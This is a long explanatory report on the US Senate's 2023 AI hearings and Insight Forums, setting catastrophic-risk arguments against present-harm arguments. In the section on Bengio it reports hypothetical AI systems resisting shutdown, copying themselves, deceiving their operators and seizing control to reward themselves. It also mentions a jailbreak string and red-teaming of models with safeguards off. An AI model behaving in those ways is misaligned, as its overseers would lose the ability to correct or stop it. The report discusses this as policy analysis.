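# Where industry, civil society and researchers disagreed on AI regulation in the US Senate's 2023 discussions

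## The 2023 Senate hearings and forums

The United States Senate spent much of 2023 asking people outside government how it should regulate artificial intelligence (AI). In public committee hearings, senators questioned company executives, researchers and other witnesses. Between 13 September and 6 December, they also hosted nine closed meetings, the AI Insight Forums, where more than 150 executives, academics, union leaders and civil rights advocates shared their views with senators and one another. Almost all accepted that government had some role, but they disagreed about which dangers to address first and whom the law should apply to.

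### Why the Senate took up AI in 2023

The immediate cause of the Senate's discussions was ChatGPT, a chatbot that OpenAI released in November 2022. At the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee's hearing *Artificial Intelligence* (2023), held on 8 March 2023, senators cited it as a possible source of convincing false information. The same month, OpenAI released a more powerful system, GPT-4. In response, Fortune (2023) reported, critics published an open letter asking AI laboratories to stop training anything stronger than GPT-4 for at least six months. Elon Musk signed it, as did the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, who both later appeared before the Senate. By December the letter had nearly 34,000 signatures.

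Senators also regretted Congress's failure to act on social media. Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, told the first of his hearings that Congress had faced the same choice then and had "failed to seize that moment". Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, made the same complaint. Dick Durbin of Illinois was more pessimistic about the remedy, pointing out that the Senate's founders had designed it to slow things down.

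### What a model is, and who controls it

Most of the proposals depended on a few technical terms. A model is a program that learns patterns from data instead of following rules that someone wrote. In written testimony excerpted in beSpacific's *Oversight of A.I*, OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman described current models as large statistical prediction machines. Someone types a request and the model predicts a likely response, much as a phone suggests the next word of a message, but on a far larger scale.

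A model's weights are the numbers that training adjusts to improve its predictions, and they store what the model has learned. Anyone with a copy of the weights can run or alter the model. The developer of a closed model therefore keeps the weights private and lets others use the model only through its own service, as OpenAI does with ChatGPT. The developer of an open-weight model posts the weights for anyone to download, which speakers in 2023 usually called "open source".

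A frontier model is a general-purpose model that is among the most capable of its time. GPT-4 was one in 2023, but models lose the label as newer ones overtake them.

The distinction between developer and deployer matters for questions of blame. The developer builds the model, and the deployer uses it in a product or a decision, as a bank does when it screens loan applicants with another firm's software. Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, reminded senators that his company was both.

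### Schumer's SAFE Innovation Framework

Senate Majority Leader Chuck Schumer, a New York Democrat, first announced an AI effort in April, according to the law firm Akin Gump's *Senate Majority Leader Schumer Continues Push for AI Framework* (2023). He set out his SAFE Innovation Framework at a Washington think tank on 21 June, after talks with more than 100 developers, executives, researchers and advocates.

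The letters in SAFE stand for security, accountability, foundations and explainability. In *Majority Leader Schumer Delivers Remarks To Launch SAFE Innovation Framework*, Schumer said security covered threats from hostile states and criminals, as well as the threat to workers' livelihoods. Accountability covered racial bias in hiring, the exploitation of children and of people with addictions, and payment for artists and writers whose work others use. Foundations meant democracy, above all elections, which he feared fabricated footage could discredit as early as 2024. Explainability was the hardest, since even experts often cannot tell why a model gives a particular answer. He wanted companies to give users a simple account of where an answer came from, but he would not force them to reveal their algorithms, because he thought that would stifle innovation and help adversaries. He left it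 to the experts to work out how to achieve both.

Schumer put innovation ahead of all four aims, calling it the "north star". Much of the rest of his framework consisted of questions, such as how to balance private AI systems against open ones, or whether federal intervention to encourage innovation was necessary. 6abc's *Schumer unveils new AI framework as Congress wades into regulatory space* noted that it contained no legislative text. The framework included the concerns of both companies seeking research money and unions worried about layoffs, which made it easy to welcome, but it gave little guidance on what to do when those concerns conflicted.

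In the speech, Schumer also proposed that experts with opposing views argue around one table, doing "years of work in a matter of months", after which the committees would write the bills. At an ordinary hearing, each senator asks questions for about five minutes, often on a different subject from the previous senator. Schumer thought that was too slow for a technology that might change before Congress acted. His co-hosts were Martin Heinrich, a New Mexico Democrat, and two Republicans, Mike Rounds of South Dakota and Todd Young of Indiana.

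### The public hearings

Several committees held AI hearings during the year without waiting for him. The Judiciary Committee's Subcommittee on Privacy, Technology, and the Law, chaired by Blumenthal with Hawley as its senior Republican, held the most sustained series. Witnesses there swore an oath, gave a short opening statement and then took questions from one senator at a time.

Blumenthal opened the 16 May hearing by playing an imitation of his own voice, produced by software trained on his Senate speeches, reading words written by ChatGPT. The Senate Judiciary Committee's transcript, *Oversight of A.I* (2024), shows that the witnesses soon disagreed about how to regulate AI, although both companies testifying asked for regulation. Altman suggested that government might license and test models above some threshold of capability. Christina Montgomery, IBM's chief privacy and trust officer,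 asked for "precision regulation", meaning rules for particular uses of AI and none for the technology itself. Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University, distrusted the companies' assurances and wanted independent scientists to examine systems before release.

By the second hearing, on 25 July, the White House had obtained voluntary safety commitments from seven AI companies. Blumenthal praised these as a start but called them "unspecific and unenforceable", and he wanted the witnesses to help him move from principles to enforceable law. The witnesses were Bengio, of the University of Montreal; Russell, of the University of California, Berkeley; and Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee's transcript, *Oversight of A.I* (2024), Amodei grouped the dangers of AI by how soon he expected them. Bias, loss of privacy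 and misinformation were already here. Misuse of AI for science, especially biology, would come next, and models autonomous enough to threaten humanity might come later. He spent most of his opening statement on biology because he judged that danger both near and severe.

On 12 September Blumenthal and Hawley presented their own blueprint, which combined licences for companies developing high-risk AI with an independent oversight body, transparency rules, national security protections and legal liability for harm. In the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I* (2025) transcript, Smith, for Microsoft, welcomed it as a strong step. William Dally, chief scientist of the chip designer NVIDIA, was open to licences in high-risk sectors, but he told the senators that uncontrollable artificial general intelligence was "science fiction, not reality". (Artificial general intelligence, or AGI,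 usually means a system that matches people across most mental work.) Woodrow Hartzog, a law professor at Boston University, was the third witness.

### The nine Insight Forums

The first forum met the next morning. *US Senate AI 'Insight Forum' Tracker* (Miller, 2023), published by Tech Policy Press, lists the dates and guests for the whole series.

| Date (2023) | Subject | Participants | Among them |
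|---|---|---|---|
| 13 September | Inaugural forum | 22 | Sam Altman; Elon Musk; Mark Zuckerberg of Meta; Elizabeth Shuler of the union federation AFL-CIO |
| 24 October | Innovation | 21 | The investor Marc Andreessen; Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute; Derrick Johnson of the NAACP |
| 1 November | Workforce | 15 | The economist Daron Acemoglu; Bonnie Castillo of National Nurses United |
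| 1 November | High-impact uses, such as lending and health care | 16 | Arvind Narayanan of Princeton; Hoan Ton-That of the facial recognition firm Clearview AI |
| 8 November | Elections and democracy | 18 | Damon Hewitt of the Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law; Jennifer Huddleston of the Cato Institute |
| 8 November | Privacy and liability | 16 | Mark Surman of the Mozilla Foundation; Samir Jain of the Center for Democracy and Technology |
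| 29 November | Transparency, explainability, intellectual property and copyright | 19 | Duncan Crabtree-Ireland of the actors' union SAG-AFTRA; Ben Sheffner of the Motion Picture Association |
| 6 December | Long-term risks and "doomsday scenarios" | 17 | Yoshua Bengio; Stuart Russell; the investor Andrew Ng |
| 6 December | National security | 21 | Alex Karp of Palantir; Patrick Toomey of the American Civil Liberties Union |

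For the opening day, Schumer's office planned two three-hour sessions. Senators could attend but could not make remarks or ask questions, according to a schedule Axios obtained and described in *Schumer's AI forum format details* (2023). Each participant had three minutes to speak on a topic of their choice, and Schumer and Rounds then led a discussion. More than 60 senators came. The later forums were shorter and drew fewer senators. Miller lists only two besides the hosts at the morning session on 6 December. The later forums were also more tightly organised. For the one on privacy and liability, Schumer planned an hour on each subject, with a different pair of senators leading each half, as Vote Smart's *Statements From The Sixth Bipartisan Senate Forum On Artificial Intelligence* records.

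Senators from both parties objected to the forums being held in private. Elizabeth Warren, a Massachusetts Democrat, attended the first forum and called private sessions for technology giants a "terrible precedent" for making law. Hawley stayed away from what he described as a "giant cocktail party for big tech". The hosts, writing as the Bipartisan Senate AI Working Group, defended the format as a way to encourage candour. They explained in their May 2024 policy roadmap that they had wanted experts to challenge one another directly. Some participants found they could speak more freely than in a hearing, but several people at the forum on high-impact uses told Miller that Ton-That had taken up a notable share of the time.

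The Judiciary hearings have official word-for-word transcripts, but the forums' secrecy makes it harder to know what people said there. The public has only written statements, Schumer's prepared remarks and whatever participants chose to tell reporters. The working group's roadmap links to statements from most speakers at the last eight forums, but to none from the first. Written statements are good evidence of participants' positions, but not of what they said to each other. At the December forum on long-term risk, for example, Schumer asked all seventeen participants to give, in thirty seconds or less, their "p(doom)", the probability they assigned to AI causing a catastrophe. Miller learned this from people who were there. Schumer's prepared text, *Senator Schumer Opening Statement* (Schumer, 2023), does not contain the question.

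### The show of hands

The best-known moment of the series also comes from a participant's account, that of its host, Schumer. He told reporters outside the first forum that he had asked the participants whether regulating AI was partly a job for government, and that "every single person raised their hands" (*Majority Leader Schumer Delivers Remarks*). He took this as a message that Congress had to try to act.

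The show of hands committed nobody to very much, because people could raise a hand whether they wanted a new agency with power to block a model's release or wanted existing bodies to do the work, such as the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the federal standards agency. Both positions had supporters in the room. Jalonick and O'Brien (2023), in *Chuck Schumer says he asked Musk, Gates and others*, reported for the Associated Press that IBM's chief executive, Arvind Krishna, opposed the licences that other companies favoured at the same meeting. They found little consensus on what regulation would look like. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a Brown University computer scientist who attended the second forum, thought the vote had at least established a baseline, but told Miller that the "what" and the "how" remained to be settled.

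The vote also reflected who was present that day. In November Huddleston, of the libertarian Cato Institute, argued that existing law already covered many of the election abuses people feared from AI, since voter intimidation is illegal whatever the tool. Hewitt thought that anyone who saw no need for regulation was denying the everyday experience of Black voters. Late that month Young said he was "frankly a little surprised" by how little disagreement he had heard over the role of government, though he expected labour questions to be more divisive.

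Much of the disagreement was about what the law should address first, and participants held three main views. Bengio, Russell and Anthropic's leaders put catastrophic risk first because they feared that upcoming models could help someone build a biological weapon or escape human control. Civil rights groups, unions and researchers such as Deborah Raji, who studies algorithmic bias, put present harms first, pointing to AI systems that were already misjudging people at work, in housing and in health care. IBM and others in business wanted use-based regulation, with strict rules for the riskiest uses of AI and no special rules for the underlying models. Both industry and its critics were divided among themselves. OpenAI and IBM disagreed about licences, and Russell and Raji had different priorities although both worked at Berkeley.

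## The case for putting catastrophic risk first

Yoshua Bengio gave the Senate its fullest argument for putting catastrophic risk first. He had helped develop deep learning, the training method behind ChatGPT, and shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's best-known prize, with Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun for that work. He testified in July 2023 and restated his case for the December forum on long-term risk, where Schumer asked everyone for their p(doom), the probability they gave to AI causing a catastrophe.

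### Bengio's argument

*Written Statement of Professor Yoshua Bengio* (2023) began with the speed of progress. In 2019 the most advanced language model, GPT-2, could not reliably count to ten. Four years later, larger systems of a similar kind could write software and advise on intellectual topics. The three prizewinners expected AGI within a few years to a few decades. Bengio argued that scientists and regulators had to start preparing immediately, even if AGI turned out to be decades away, because it might arrive within five years and they would probably need longer than that to prepare.

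He then argued that nobody knows how to make an advanced system reliably do what its developers intend, which researchers call the alignment problem. In his July testimony (*Written Testimony of Professor Yoshua Bengio*, 2023), Bengio had compared this problem to drafting a contract. No contract can list every circumstance, so a contractor can follow its wording and still defeat its purpose. An AI system can likewise meet its stated goal in a way nobody wanted. Making the system more capable does not solve this, because skill at reaching a goal is separate from the choice of goal. Bengio saw the same fault in existing products, such as vision systems that recognise Black people's faces less accurately.

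Bengio described three ways a powerful system could end up with a harmful goal. The simplest is that a person gives it one, for example by instructing an autonomous system to put its own survival first. He noted that some AI researchers had publicly welcomed the idea of machines replacing humanity.

A system could also end up with a harmful goal because its developers fail to build in the goals and limits they want. Researchers had already found that typing a certain string of characters before a request made ChatGPT answer without its usual restrictions, even when the request was for instructions to build weapons.

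The last route to catastrophe is through training. Developers cannot write human moral judgement as a formula, so they reward a model for good behaviour and penalise it for bad, but they cannot check which goals this instils. A capable enough system might adopt the reward as its goal and take control from its operators to give itself the reward.

The evidence for these routes was uneven in 2023. Deliberate misuse needs only a malicious person and a capable system. The ChatGPT example showed that safety limits could fail, but the chatbot was following a user's instructions and had no aim of its own. Bengio relied mainly on theoretical results for the reward route.

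He expected a capable system to resist being turned off, whatever its goal and without any malice, because it could not reach that goal once it was off. It might copy itself to other computers, acquire money or deceive the people in charge. People could also lose control gradually, by handing more and more decisions to AI because it was faster and cheaper and their competitors were doing the same. Bengio answered the objection that a developer could simply unplug a dangerous system by saying that an unscrupulous developer might have ordered the dangerous behaviour, and an honest one might be earning too much from the system to stop it.

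Bengio feared that, even if alignment were solved, a company or government in control of a far superior system could use it to dominate everyone else, economically or by force. A system that could design a lethal and contagious virus would be dangerous even if it were poor at everything else. He therefore opposed leaving the release of the most powerful models to company executives. He also proposed several publicly funded, non-profit laboratories in different democracies, so that if one lost control of its system or fell into the wrong hands, the others could help defend against it. This proposal is in tension with the rest of his case, because more laboratories building such systems means more places where something could go wrong. He acknowledged part of the problem, warning that the effort must not start the race it was meant to prevent.

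Bengio admitted that there was "a limit to how confident we can be" about dangers nobody had reproduced in a laboratory, but he still wanted governments to act before there was proof. He argued that people tend to close loopholes only after someone has exploited them, and that with a superhuman system they might get only a few chances. He thought developers should have to show that a potentially dangerous system was safe, as drug companies do with a new medicine. At the July hearing (Hendrix, 2023, *Transcript*, Tech Policy Press), he estimated that good regulation could cut the probability of a rogue AI by "maybe a factor of a hundred". He did not show senators the calculation, so the figure is better read as a measure of how much he thought regulation could achieve.

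### Russell, Bourgon and Tegmark

Stuart Russell had spent a decade on what he called the problem of control, or how people can keep power forever over systems more powerful than themselves. *Written Statement of Stuart Russell* (2023) named the most obvious failure after King Midas, who wished that everything he touched would turn to gold and found that his food did too. Russell's modern example was social media. Companies set their recommendation software to maximise clicks, and the software did so by manipulating users and polarising societies. He thought language models were worse in one respect, since their developers do not know what objectives the models have. Developers train them to imitate people, so they may pick up human goals.

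Russell worried about machines becoming more competent than people, and he dismissed the film plot in which a machine becomes conscious and turns on its makers. In his example, a chess player loses to a program because it plays better, whether or not it is conscious. He was cautious about how close AGI was, calling language models "probably a piece of the AGI puzzle" and saying that nobody yet knew what other pieces were missing. He still wanted to prepare, because preparing too late would be far worse than preparing too early.

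Russell differed from Bengio mainly in how much proof he hoped to get. He favoured methods that offer mathematical guarantees over those that amount to best efforts. His model was nuclear power. As he recalled, designers once had to show that a major core accident would happen no more than once in 10,000 years, and now have to show no more than once in 10 million. AI had no comparable standard. In the meantime, he proposed immediately removing a system from the market if it crossed a "red line", such as copying itself or breaking into other computers. He expected the threat of a recall to push companies to learn how their own systems worked.

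Malo Bourgon went further than either professor. He ran the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Berkeley non-profit that has studied the safety of smarter-than-human AI since 2000. Bengio considered catastrophe "a distinct possibility, not a remote one". Bourgon (2023), in *Written statement of MIRI CEO Malo Bourgon to the AI Insight Forum*, expected loss of control if developers built smarter-than-human AI with anything like current knowledge. He thought human extinction was the most likely outcome if they built it before solving alignment.

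Bourgon's reasoning started from how developers make AI systems. They design a learning procedure and then, in effect, grow a model from data, but they cannot interpret the trillions of numbers inside it. MIRI thought alignment might take several generations of research. Bourgon compared people's position with that of the many species that humans have wiped out over 10,000 years, mostly without hostility, because human goals conflicted with theirs. The comparison shows how extinction could happen without malice, but the stronger claim that extinction is the most likely result rests on MIRI's judgement of how hard alignment is. Bourgon did not think existing systems posed such a threat.

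He therefore went further, asking for a US-led coalition of countries that would neither build smarter-than-human AI nor allow anyone else to until scientists broadly agreed it was safe. The coalition would enforce this by controlling advanced chips, because they are expensive and hard to obtain. It would deny them to outsiders, and its members would keep theirs in a limited number of monitored data centres, with no exceptions for governments or armed forces.

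Max Tegmark, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and president of the Future of Life Institute, addressed the October forum on innovation. In *Written Statement of Dr. Max Tegmark to the AI Insight Forum*, Tegmark (2023) divided AI into systems built for one task, general-purpose systems that people can control, and uncontrollable systems far beyond human ability. He argued that the first two could deliver nearly all the benefits anyone had imagined, so there was no need to build the third. He also warned that a disaster could ruin the AI industry. After the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, he said, the United States authorised no new nuclear plants for more than 30 years.

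Tegmark's categories make his case look more settled than it was. He called vastly superhuman systems uncontrollable "by definition", but Bengio and Russell thought controlling them was an unsolved research problem that might have a solution. Nobody had found a solution by 2023, so both views led to much the same practical advice.

### The pause letter

Tegmark's Future of Life Institute organised the open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (March 2023), and he complained that many headlines had missed its point. The letter called for a six-month pause in training that was public and verifiable and included all the main developers. If they would not agree to it quickly, the letter said, governments should impose one.

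During those months, laboratories and independent experts were to write shared safety rules that would make systems "safe beyond a reasonable doubt", and outside experts would check compliance. The signatories wanted developers to work to make existing systems more accurate, secure and easier to understand, and did not ask for a halt to AI research in general. They also asked policymakers for measures including new regulators, tracking of the largest computing facilities, liability for harm and public money for safety research.

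The letter called for a six-month pause, but Bengio thought serious preparation could take more than five years, and Bourgon spoke of generations. The letter is easier to understand as an attempt to interrupt a race than as a timetable for solving alignment. In July, Blumenthal told the witnesses that he did not think a pause would happen, and compared the industry to a gold rush in the Wild West with hardly any law enforcement.

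### Amodei's forecast about biology

Loss of control was hard to test in 2023 because the systems in question did not exist. Dario Amodei of Anthropic gave senators a more specific warning, that within two to three years AI might let many more people carry out a large-scale biological attack (Amodei, 2023, *Written Testimony of Dario Amodei, Ph.D*).

He based the warning on a six-month study. According to Anthropic's *Frontier threats red teaming for AI safety* (2023), the company spent more than 150 hours with biosecurity experts on red teaming, or deliberately trying to draw harmful behaviour out of a system. The experts used a version of the model without the public version's protective monitoring. They found that it sometimes gave accurate, detailed information at an expert's level, though not often in most areas, and that larger models did better. Anthropic judged that the help a malicious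 person could get was "likely small today, but growing relatively fast". It withheld the details because they were sensitive, so the public could not check the result.

Amodei reached the date by extrapolating the growth in systems' power, which he estimated by multiplying the number of chips used to train a system, the speed of those chips and the efficiency of the algorithms. By his figures, the number of chips grew two- to fivefold a year, their speed doubled every one to two years and the algorithms became about twice as efficient each year. Together, these gains increased power roughly six to twenty times a year. However, these figures measure what goes into a model and do not show when it will be able to help someone through a particular laboratory procedure.

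In writing, Amodei said the danger would arise if developers and governments did not put appropriate safeguards in place. He left this condition out of his spoken opening but returned to it near the end of the hearing, when he named "2025, 2026, maybe even some chance of 2024" as the years by which restraints had to exist, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's transcript. The condition makes the forecast harder to judge, since the absence of an attack could mean either that the danger was exaggerated or that the safeguards worked. Experiments that give people a model with its safeguards removed are a better test.

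### What later studies found

On written tests, the models improved about as fast as Amodei had predicted. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, noted that in early 2025 OpenAI's o3 model beat 94% of expert virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialities. Beginners could use some of this knowledge too. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), novices answered biology questions on a computer, and AI raised their accuracy to over 17%, from about 5% with only the internet.

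Tests of planning an attack are closer to the real danger than tests of answering questions, and their results changed during 2025. In March, Anthropic reported that its latest model gave novices some help, but that even the best plan contained mistakes that would have made it fail. It later released Claude Opus 4 with stricter protections against weapons-related requests, because it could no longer confidently rule out that the model would help people who had basic scientific training. Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) describes trials in which people had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Those using Claude 4 models without safeguards scored much higher than those with only the internet, and made substantially fewer critical errors. Anthropic called the stricter protections a precaution and did not claim to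 have shown that the model could enable an attack.

The best evidence about practical work comes from a randomised trial in the summer of 2025, two years after Amodei testified. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) gave 153 people with little laboratory experience eight weeks to attempt five tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence. Half could use only the internet, while the rest could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety filters switched off. Neither group received training in the techniques.

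| Result | With AI | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Completed all three core tasks | 5.2% (4 of 77) | 6.6% (5 of 76) |
| Succeeded at growing cells | 68.8% | 55.3% |

Neither difference was statistically significant. The AI group got further through the procedures, with a higher share of its members completing 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. But the models often gave wrong genetic sequences or recommended the wrong materials, and both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource.

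So few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a moderate effect. Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical one about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. AI may therefore have slightly reduced the chance of success or more than doubled it, but a dramatic improvement is unlikely. For comparison, the forecasters in the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* expected that if a future trial found a fivefold improvement, a human-caused outbreak would be about twice as likely.

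Amodei was therefore right about how quickly models would acquire expert knowledge, but by mid-2025 they had not made novices competent in a laboratory. His forecast ran to mid-2026, and developers have released more capable models since the trial. The trial also did not cover trained biologists, who already have many of the practical skills the novices lacked.

### Why company leaders kept building

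In May 2023 Amodei, Sam Altman and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, joined Bengio and Russell in signing a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. All three executives went on developing frontier models. In his testimony, Amodei asked why he would build the technology if he believed the risks were so severe. He answered that the benefits would be profound, for example in treating cancer, and that if the United States gave up the technology, adversaries would have it instead. He also said that research on making powerful AI safe often requires powerful AI, so a safety-minded company needed to be at the frontier.

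The researchers had answers to concerns about losing AI's benefits and falling behind foreign competitors. Tegmark thought people could have the benefits without superhuman systems, and he blamed investors and the pursuit of profit for the race to build them. Russell told the July hearing, shortly after a visit to China, that Americans had "slightly overstated" the threat and that Chinese developers were mostly building inferior copies. He was describing the situation in 2023, and he added that China clearly intended to lead. Bourgon took the competition more seriously, so he wanted an international coalition and export controls before expecting any country to hold back.

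Bengio partly agreed with Amodei's third reason, that society might need safe, powerful AI to defend itself against the dangerous kind, but he did not want companies in charge of developing it. He told senators that the work should not mix making money with defending humanity. Similarly, Bourgon did not expect Anthropic's voluntary safety policy to withstand the financial incentive to keep building more capable models.

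Amodei accepted that the law might have to slow his company down. He wanted compulsory safety tests before release, and he told senators there was "a real possibility" that they would substantially slow AI development, and that this might be necessary. He would accept limits that applied to every American developer, but would keep building while he waited for Congress to pass them.

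## The case for putting present harms first

Civil rights groups and researchers who study AI in use wanted the Senate to start with the harm AI was already doing. Janet Haven made the fullest case for this at the December forum on long-term risk, where Bengio, Russell and Bourgon were also guests. She ran Data & Society, a non-profit institute that studies the social effects of AI, and sat on the expert committee that advises the president on AI.

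### Haven's argument from evidence

In *Written Statement of Janet Haven*, Haven (2023) argued that policy needs evidence, and that the evidence about AI concerned harms Americans were already suffering. She pointed to lost opportunities at work, racially biased medical treatment, arbitrary decisions about benefits and civil rights abuses in policing. She accepted that AI might one day cause a catastrophe, but she considered such threats "unprovable and unfalsifiable" and did not want them to distract Congress from problems it could already address. She noted that the politicians who tried to prevent nuclear war had clear evidence of what nuclear weapons do to people, while nobody had equivalent evidence about AI.

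Haven also argued that laws against present harms would help with later ones. If Congress made developers test their systems, report the results and disclose their training data, people could spot new dangers as they emerged. Researchers had already learned about the weapons risk by testing whether a model could help create poisons. Knowing what was in the training data would also help developers leave out material that could teach a model to make chemical weapons.

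She wanted the law to protect people's option to refuse a system, or stop using it, if tests showed that it was unsafe, did not work or violated people's rights. She had in mind software that arbitrarily denies people housing or elder care, but she thought that anyone worried about human extinction would need the same option.

Haven's poison example weakens her claim that nobody can test catastrophic scenarios, because people can test parts of them. Hong and colleagues later did so by giving novices AI in a laboratory. Her objection is stronger against predictions about a superintelligence, since nobody had built one to test. But refusal might not help there, because it works only if people can still turn the system off, and Bengio feared they could not.

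### A health-care algorithm that confused cost with need

Haven and two other researchers who advised the Senate that year cited the same study of racial bias in medicine, *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019). It examined software that American health systems used to choose patients for extra care. Places were limited, so the software gave each patient a score to help identify those with the greatest need. Software of this type affected millions of people.

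Outsiders can usually show that an algorithm treats groups differently but cannot see why. According to MIT OpenCourseWare's lecture slides on the study, this team had the algorithm's predictions, the data behind them and records of what later happened to the patients. It had about 100,000 scores, one per patient per year.

When Obermeyer and colleagues compared Black and white patients with the same score, the Black patients were considerably sicker. The software predicted how much a patient's care would cost, not how ill the patient was. Health systems spent less on Black patients than on equally sick white patients because Black patients had less access to care, so the software underestimated their need. Correcting this would have raised Black patients' share of the extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%.

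A simple accuracy check would have missed the problem, because the software predicted costs equally well for both groups. *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* uses the case as a well-known example of label bias, in which what a system predicts is a poor stand-in for what people care about.

*AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* points out that the team studied one algorithm at one academic medical centre and warned that the result might not apply elsewhere. The team also developed a corrected version of the algorithm that was both fairer and more accurate. More recent work has made this bias easier to detect. In *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases*, researchers could identify the misleading measure and choose a better one from a sample of 1,024 patients, or 3% of the available data. Researchers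 can therefore find and correct this kind of bias if they are given the data.

It was less clear who should have caught the problem. Narayanan (2023) told senators in *The urgent need for accountability in predictive AI* that hospitals had blamed Optum, which supplied the software. Optum answered that the software predicted costs accurately, as designed, which implied that the hospitals were at fault for using it to judge need.

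### False arrests after facial recognition matches

Haven's evidence on policing included the recent arrest of Porcha Woodruff, a 32-year-old Black woman, in Detroit. Police arrested her for robbery and carjacking after facial recognition software matched her to surveillance footage, as Cwiek (2023) reported in *Third person sues Detroit Police over false arrest based on facial recognition*. She was eight months pregnant, and the police held her for 11 hours, according to Popular Science's *Pregnant woman arrested after facial recognition tech error*.

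More cases have since come to light. In *Florida Man Sues Police Over Wrongful Arrest* (2026), the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) counted 15 people in the United States whom police had wrongly arrested after a false facial recognition match. The earliest case in the ACLU of Georgia's list, *More than a dozen wrongful arrests due to police reliance*, dates from February 2019. In one of the longest detentions, Kimberlee Williams, an Oklahoma woman, spent six months in jail over bank frauds in Maryland, according to the OECD's *Facial Recognition AI Misidentifies Woman, Leading to Wrongful Six-Month Incarceration* (2026).

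Fifteen is a minimum, since it includes only cases that became public. It also isn't enough to calculate how often the software leads to a false arrest, because that would require knowing how many searches the police ran.

The software was only partly to blame. The ACLU of Maryland says tests have repeatedly found more false matches for people of colour, women, the old and the young, and most of the people in the known cases were Black. But Biometric Update's *Wrongful arrest based on false FRT match sparks lawsuit from Florida man* notes that the best algorithms now show very small differences between groups in federal tests. The Florida man, Robert Dillon, is white. The ACLU says police used the match to get a warrant while concealing evidence that he could not have committed the crime, which took place in a city he had never visited. In Williams's case, too, the authorities relied on the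 match without properly checking it. More accurate software would produce fewer false matches, but police could still act on the remaining ones without investigating them.

### Systems that fail everybody

Suresh Venkatasubramanian, the Brown University computer scientist, had described other kinds of failure to the Senate in March, before the forums began. *Remarks delivered by Suresh Venkatasubramanian* (2023) lists several, including systems so opaque that nobody can detect their errors.

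Venkatasubramanian's examples were mostly mundane. One company's cameras marked its delivery drivers down when other cars cut in front of them, and some drivers lost bonuses. Software for directing police patrols learned from past arrests, so it kept sending officers back to neighbourhoods they already visited, even if crime was higher elsewhere. The new arrests then became data for its next predictions. He told senators that collecting more data does not necessarily help, because data with the same biases can make the problem worse.

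Alexandra Reeve Givens, who heads the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, described a much larger failure at the same hearing. Design errors in a Michigan system called MiDAS led it to wrongly classify up to 40,000 people's unemployment claims as fraudulent, according to the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee's record. The state took money from people's wages and bank accounts, and some of those people went bankrupt. After years of litigation, the state paid victims millions of dollars.

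Narayanan, a Princeton computer scientist, thought debates about bias often skipped a more basic question. Discussing some products, such as software that judges job candidates by analysing video of them, he asked Miller, "do they work for anyone?" An example from Givens illustrates Narayanan's concern. A reporter trying out an automated interview system answered its questions in German, and it still rated her a 73% match for the job.

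Narayanan was mainly concerned with predictive AI, which estimates what a person will do or what will happen to them. He argued that it has a limit other kinds of AI do not, because outcomes such as whether someone will repay a loan depend partly on events that nobody can know about in advance. A translation program does not have this problem, because the meaning is already in the text. Progress in chatbots therefore did not show that predictive tools were improving.

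Narayanan cited a tool from the health software company Epic that was meant to warn hospitals which patients were at risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. On a standard scale where guessing scores 50% and perfect prediction scores 100%, Epic claimed 76% to 83%. An independent evaluation found 63%, but by then hundreds of hospitals had adopted the tool. Tools that predict whether a defendant will commit another crime scored about 70%, no better than a formula using only age and number of prior arrests. Narayanan knew of no peer-reviewed evidence that any automated hiring tool worked.

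The sepsis result shows that one product was poor and that its maker had oversold it, but it does not show whether a better one is possible. The comparison with the two-variable formula is stronger evidence of a limit, because specialised tools could not outperform a formula using two facts that any court already has.

Having a person check the software's answer did not reliably solve the problem. Toronto used an AI tool to predict whether the water at a public beach was safe for swimming. On most of the days the tool classified as safe, the water was unsafe. The tool was not supposed to make the decision alone, but Narayanan reported that city officials never questioned its recommendations.

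### Voter suppression before and after AI

Damon Hewitt, president of the Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law, based his case on robocalls made without AI. Before the 2020 election, Jack Burkman and Jacob Wohl sent 85,000 of these calls, largely to Black Americans, to discourage them from voting by mail. The recording falsely said that the police would use information from postal voting to carry out warrants and that credit card companies would use it to collect debts. Hewitt (2023), in *Written Statement of Damon T. Hewitt*, put the cost of the calls at $1,000, plus a few hundred dollars for a voice actor.

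Burkman and Wohl had chosen their targets by zip code. Hewitt warned that someone with AI could buy data on individual Black voters for as little as eight cents a person, write messages in several languages and clone the voice of somebody the voters trusted. He told Miller that AI was a "force multiplier" for existing discrimination. He was especially worried about a false message on election day saying that a polling place had closed, because it might keep people from voting before anyone could correct it.

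Hewitt's organisation sued, and a federal court ordered the men to stop. It later ruled that the calls had violated the Voting Rights Act and the Ku Klux Klan Act, a law against conspiracies to deny people their rights. The outcome supports Jennifer Huddleston's view that existing law already covered such abuses. But the ruling came in March 2023, more than two years after the election, which supports Hewitt's view that a remedy after the fact is not enough. Hewitt's warning about AI was also a forecast, but it was much less speculative than Bengio's because the necessary tools already existed.

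### What alignment and accuracy leave out

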